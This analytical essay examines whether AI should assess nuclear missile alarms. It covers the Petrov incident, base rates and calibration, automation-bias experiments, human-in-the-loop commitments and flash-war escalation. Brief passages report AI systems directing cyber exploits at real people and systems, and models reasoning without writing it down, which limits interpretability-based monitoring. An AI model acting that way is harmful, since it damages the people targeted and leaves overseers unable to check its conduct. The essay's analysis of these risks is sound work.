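In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Bläsius and Siekmann write that regulations required Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, to pass the warning on, since checks had found the satellite in order. He thought the Americans were unlikely to attack with only five missiles, so he reported it as a false alarm and prevented a catastrophe. In their English article of 2021, Bläsius and Siekmann write that an AI system would have been more likely to judge the attack real and would have started the counterattack. Their German article of the same year qualifies this with "möglicherweise" (possibly).

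Part of the claim is a matter of record, because a computer did assess the alarm and got it wrong. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022) notes that the system's designers were particularly proud that computers made the assessment. But the same article disputes that a launch would have followed. The computer sent such an alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed it. The Soviet Union also planned to absorb an attack before retaliating. On this account, the General Staff would at most have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible, and no missile would have launched before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

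*The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), published by the Russian think tank PIR Center, goes further and treats the incident as routine. It cites a retired general, Vasily Lata, who said that the satellites were still in trial operation and outside the control loop. It also says that the main warning centre would have checked the alarm against other sensors. The article is openly hostile to Western coverage of Petrov, and its description of an "ordinary routine moment" is hard to reconcile with the "stern conversation" that the minister of defence reportedly had with the system's chief designer afterwards. The two accounts still agree on the chain of command.

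The English version therefore claims too much. A machine in Petrov's post would probably have reported the false alarm, but it could have started a counterattack only if the Soviet Union had given it authority that Petrov did not have. The German "possibly" is easier to defend. Programmers could also build Petrov's reasoning into a machine, with a rule that an attack with five missiles is implausible. But that rule would not have helped with the 2,200 missiles reported in 1979, and an enemy who learned of it could begin with a small strike on the leadership.

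In a 2021 German television documentary, summarised in Neue Entspannungspolitik's *Dokumentation des SWR*, the case for human judgment is that people consider that an alarm may be false, know what their decision means, and have so far always decided against a nuclear strike. However, all those alarms were false, so a rule never to launch would have had the same record. This record is good evidence that people hesitate, which is valuable in itself, but it cannot show that they can tell a false alarm from a real one.

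### The airliner over Tehran

Bläsius and Siekmann argue in favour of machines using the case of the Ukrainian airliner that an Iranian air-defence crew shot down in January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had just attacked American positions in Iraq in retaliation for the killing of General Soleimani, and the crew expected the United States to strike back. As in the earlier example, the base rate matters: the crew assumed an attack was so likely that a weak signal was enough for them to fire. Bläsius and Siekmann base their case for a machine on two further clues, the size of the radar signal and civil flight plans.

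Iran's Civil Aviation Organization gave a further cause in its final report of March 2021. According to the report, the crew had moved their missile unit and failed to realign it properly, so its direction readings were off by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from Tehran's airport therefore seemed to be approaching the city. The crew then fired without the permission their procedures required. Canadian officials criticised the report for offering little evidence, so the explanation is not certain.

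If it is true, it weakens the argument that a computer would have avoided the crew's mistake. A computer connected to the same radar would have received the same wrong direction and might have found no matching airliner in the flight plans. The size of the signal and the aircraft's transponder, which broadcasts its identity, would still have pointed to a civilian flight. A machine that weighed these clues could well have done better than the crew, but one that relied mainly on position and heading could have repeated their mistake. A nuclear warning system also has nothing as convenient as flight plans for most of the objects it detects, although states can announce missile tests and space launches in advance.

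### Learning from attacks that never happened

Today's AI could combine far more clues than the computers of 1960 or 1983, but it has to learn from examples how much weight to give each one. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, thinks machine learning could help leaders in a crisis because it works without fear or anger. But he agrees with Singer that nobody has training data from a nuclear war. Developers have records of older missile launches but would have to simulate much of the rest, including launches of newer weapons with few test flights. He cites image classifiers that failed when someone merely rotated the objects in the picture. Classifiers have improved greatly since then, but developers still lack data from real attacks.

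Simulated data also affect a model's probabilities. Developers might well train a detector on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, so that it has enough examples of both. If it then gives a signal a 99.9 per cent probability of being an attack, the signal is about a thousand times as likely under an attack as without one. At the base rate of 1 in 10 million for calm periods, the true probability would be about 1 in 10,000. Engineers can easily correct for this if they know the real base rate, but nobody can measure it.

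A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that nine out of ten signals rated 90 per cent likely to be attacks are attacks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo and colleagues, 2017) found that image classifiers of the time were overconfident, and that a simple adjustment of their scores removed most of the error. The adjustment requires examples with known answers. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019) tested such methods under distribution shift, when the data differ from the training data. Calibration became worse as images were increasingly blurred and distorted, even for models that had been well calibrated on familiar images. A first real attack, or a war in which both sides jam each other's sensors, would also cause a distribution shift. Engineers can check a detector's calibration every day on harmless signals but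 not on attacks.

A model that withholds a verdict when its answer would be unreliable would be safer. Research on language models, the systems behind chatbots, suggests that this depends partly on what developers reward. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests give no credit for answering "I don't know", so a model scores best by guessing. Their argument is about language models answering factual questions, but developers who scored a missile detector only on right answers would also favour one that always gives a verdict.

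Developers could instead build a detector that reports "unclear" when a signal resembles nothing in its training data. The moon over Greenland would probably have been such a signal. A state prepared to wait for the impact before responding could accept that answer. Under launch on warning, the staff would have only minutes to decide the hardest cases, with little help from the machine.

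## Whether people can check the machine in minutes, and what follows when errors cannot be undone

Bläsius and Siekmann doubt that staff could correct a machine's mistake during an alarm, since its assessment may rest on hundreds of features and seldom comes with simple reasons. Even if the system listed the features that mattered, staff would have no time to check them. As bidt puts it, "The staff can only believe what the machine delivers," so a human formally decides but has no real choice.

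This argument combines a lack of time with opacity, meaning the lack of an explanation that a person can follow and check. An officer with five minutes to check 300 features would have one second for each. The same would be true with an older, rule-based program that could print every rule it had applied. The argument therefore does not need an account of how neural networks work, and Marischka thinks Bläsius was probably right to leave one out of his 2026 book.

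If nobody can check the system's reasoning during an alarm, engineers have to check it in the years before, and that is when opacity does the most harm. Engineers can read a written rule and notice that it would treat any large echo as an attack. A neural network contains no such rule to read, so they depend much more on tests, which are of limited use for events that have never happened.

The last step of the argument is too strong. People can test a computer's conclusion without retracing how it was reached. American staff did this in 1979 and 1980 when they asked what other sensors showed, and Petrov did it when he judged an attack with only five missiles implausible. But such checks require other evidence or background knowledge, and people might have very little of either if an alarm came in the middle of a war.

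### What researchers can read inside a neural network

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has a team whose main aim for years was to break such networks down into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce the network's behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on safety work that should be useful within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Translating parts of a model's internal activity into text works better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team has also turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

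The Jacobian lens, one of the newer tools, reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It estimates how small changes inside the network affect what comes later, averaging over many positions in a text, some of which add mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar internal states, makes a separate estimate for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. This version shows more reliably which intermediate results a model used, though they ask readers to treat the work like preliminary remarks at a lab meeting.

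A comparable tool for a missile detector might show that the network had also registered something like reflected sunlight. That would be a good reason to check another sensor, but it would not establish what the object was. Radar classifiers differ from language models and may be much smaller, so they could be easier to explain.

The findings apply more directly to a language model that summarises an alarm for the staff. Lindsey is concerned that models increasingly do their reasoning without writing it down, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. An officer could read such a model's summary in a minute and find it clear, but still not learn what led to the model's verdict.

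### Do people believe the machine?

Experiments on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence speaks against it, can test whether staff would believe the output. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds they completed ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds an AI or a human analyst then gave advice, and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

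Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This figure understates the influence of the advice, because random advice contradicts a first answer only half the time. If few people changed an answer the adviser agreed with, participants switched in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed. Some of them were right to switch. They also had good reason to doubt themselves, since they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing.

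The predicted rate of switching after advice from an AI was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People who were better at the task switched less often after AI advice. The rate was 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had got every practice round wrong.

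Soldiers may be less likely to follow an AI's mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people from the earlier sample who had been to university and had done the same task. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the others. The cadets had done far better during practice, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this in their statistical model. They think training is a likely reason, but the comparison cannot prove it.

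Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials. That number is hard to interpret because only a change of answer counted as following the advice, so it seems to include people who were right from the start and kept their answer.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser was said to be well tested. That is sensible, but a nuclear warning system would always come with such an assurance. They cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is constantly accurate than when its accuracy varies. Messmer notes that Petrov knew the Soviet system was new and relatively untested. An officer whose detector had made no mistake in twenty years would lack that reason for doubt. Explanations do not reliably solve the problem, because those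 that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

Participants in the experiments saw the aircraft themselves and gave an answer before receiving any advice, whereas early-warning staff in a nuclear alarm see the missile only through the machine. That should make the staff more dependent on it. But mistakes in the experiments had no consequences, and Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rose, which could make the staff less dependent.

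In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries misidentified friendly aircraft in two accidents that killed three people, although human operators were involved. In 1988, however, according to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down. People can therefore disbelieve a machine, and sometimes they are wrong to. Bläsius and Siekmann make a better argument when they remark that a human decision may depend on who is on duty and in what state of mind. Petrov's doubt averted disaster, but no procedure can ensure that the next officer will share it.

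### Whether AI would give leaders more time

If lack of time is the main difficulty, faster machines might help. Like Messmer, Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that quicker recognition of a launch "could buy back time for the decision-maker". Leaders could then deliberate instead of making a snap judgement, and they would feel less pressure to act on a false warning.

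A leader's time to decide is the time between detection and impact, minus the time needed for analysis, conferences and transmitting an order. AI can shorten the analysis and perhaps the conferences, but it can't save more time than these steps now take, which may not be much in the already highly automated American system. Singer estimates that hypersonic weapons will shorten the decision window by more than five minutes, so AI would have to save that much just to make up the loss. It would probably recover only part of the time lost to hypersonic weapons, though it would give leaders more time against older missiles.

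Officials who distrust the AI could spend the saved minutes checking its result, so the leader might not get them. Horowitz describes periods when people trust a technology less than it deserves, and they might then fail to recognize a false alarm that the AI had correctly identified. Singer adds that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the early days and later set them aside. Two extra minutes would not be enough time to reconsider in this way.

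A government that gave up launch on warning would gain far more time than any algorithm could offer. Under Horowitz's theory, states confident of their second-strike capability have little reason to take risks with AI, which suggests they are more likely to give it up. More vulnerable nuclear powers, such as North Korea or Pakistan, may find automation more tempting, and they are also least able to wait before launching.

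### Rules that require a human decision

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. France and Britain made similar commitments in a joint paper with the United States for the 2022 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Horowitz's examples of such commitments do not include Russia. In 2025 Messmer proposed that all nuclear-armed states join the Biden–Xi agreement or make their own declarations. About sixty countries have also endorsed a political declaration on military AI, which calls on governments to train staff against automation bias.

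American commitments go further on paper. Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised one "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". Because it includes "informing", the promise covers the assessment of an alarm as well as the launch order.

As Horowitz, Singer and Messmer describe them, none of these texts guarantees the human a minimum time to decide or a second source of evidence. A president who gave the order ninety seconds after an alarm, knowing only what the computer had reported, would comply with them. Staff regulations can weaken the rule further. Petrov was a human in the loop, but according to Messmer he received a reprimand for not following his regulations. bidt's summary mentions a newer danger, that an attacker might use deepfakes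 to add fake superiors to the conference that assesses an alarm.

Bläsius is therefore right that requiring a person to approve a nuclear launch is a weak safeguard against a false alarm. The requirement is still worth having, because it rules out a system like the Soviet Perimeter in its reported automatic form and allows for the chance that somebody will refuse. To answer his objection, a state would have to guarantee whoever approves the launch enough time and independent evidence to make a judgement, and no state that relies on launch on warning can do so.

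### Flash war

A human decision has a different value when machines react to each other. In passages that Marischka quotes, Bläsius warns of a "flash war", a chain reaction of autonomous attacks and counterattacks that escalates too quickly for people to control. One system might mistake a harmless action for an attack and respond. The opposing system would detect a real attack and respond in turn, which would appear to confirm the first system's false alarm.

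The danger depends on the rule for responding as well as on the speed. Suppose two systems exchange one blow per second and each reply is 10 per cent stronger than the last. After a minute the blows are about 300 times as strong as the first, and an official who needed that minute to understand the situation would act too late. If each reply were 10 per cent weaker, the exchange would die away. Designers can choose the second rule for their own system but not for the enemy's, and a government may fear that restraint will look like weakness.

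Bläsius considers such a chain reaction possible between cyberweapons too. AI systems that detect an attack might imitate it, and neither side would run out of weapons, because software can be used repeatedly. In *Eskalierende KI, wachsender Widerstand* (Escalating AI, growing resistance, 2026), Marischka argues that Anthropic's Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, has brought this within reach. Lindsey confirms that Claude and other AI systems have already directed cyber exploits at real people and systems. A flash war would also require opposing systems that are allowed to strike back without human approval.

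The name recalls the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes and stock exchanges later cancelled many of the trades. Nobody could cancel an exchange of fire. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the one the United States and the Soviet Union made for incidents at sea, so that governments could tell each other when an incident was an accident. He expects it to work best in peacetime.

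As long as every nuclear launch needs a human order, a flash war between conventional or cyber systems cannot become nuclear by itself. The person responsible can prevent a launch by withholding that order, even without understanding what the machines are doing. But the fighting would create the kind of crisis in which a false missile alarm is most believable.

### Errors that nobody can undo

A simple calculation shows how much the irreversibility of a nuclear war should count when an alarm arrives. Let *P* be the probability that the alarm is real. If the state waits and the attack is real, it suffers a loss *W*, because it can retaliate with fewer weapons. If it launches and the alarm is false, it causes a nuclear war that would not have happened, a loss *F*. Launching has the smaller expected loss only if

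*P* > *F* / (*F* + *W*)

If launching on a false alarm would do a thousand times as much harm (*F*) as waiting during a real attack (*W*), the alarm must be more than 99.9 per cent certain to justify a launch. *W* is larger for a state that could lose its whole deterrent by waiting, and if *F* were only nine times as large as *W*, 90 per cent would be enough. Bläsius rejects launch on warning whatever the figures, and this calculation does not quite support that. It does rule out launch on warning in practice for a state whose forces would survive an attack, because the probability that an alarm is real (*P*) depends on a base rate that nobody can measure, so no one could show that an alarm had passed such a high threshold.

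His maxim about probabilities that stay above zero extends the argument from one alarm to a policy that continues for decades. As the example of a risk that halves every year showed, the maxim fails if the risk shrinks fast enough. To find out how fast that is, let *p*ₖ be the risk of a mistaken nuclear war in year *k*, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through *n* years is then

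(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

With each yearly risk below 100 per cent, this product shrinks to zero only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit.

| Yearly risk | War within 100 years | War at some time |
|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 63% | certain |
| 0.1% every year | 9.5% | certain |
| 1% at first, falling by a tenth each year | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1% at first, halving each year | just under 2% | just under 2% |
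| 1%, then 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on | about 5% | certain |

The maxim is correct for the first two rows and the last, and false for the other two. Even where it is correct, the eventual certainty of war may mean little. In the last row, the probability of war would take about 10³⁰ years to reach one half. How fast that probability grows matters more to anyone alive today than whether it eventually reaches 100 per cent.

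People also use probabilities to describe their own uncertainty. Someone who thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2 per cent or zero would put next year's risk at 1 per cent. They would never have grounds to lower that estimate to exactly zero, yet they would put the probability of a war ever happening at only 50 per cent. Since nobody knows the true risk, the maxim cannot prove that a nuclear war will start by mistake.

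Even a small yearly risk accumulates if it stays constant, which is a strong reason not to accept it. Lowering the risk from 1 per cent a year to 0.1 per cent would reduce the risk over a century from 63 per cent to 9.5 per cent, and would give governments time to lower it further. The yearly risk is roughly the number of serious false alarms multiplied by the chance that one of them leads to a launch. Better sensors and software mainly reduce the number of alarms. Giving up launch on warning reduces the chance that any of them ends in war, including alarms with causes no engineer has foreseen.
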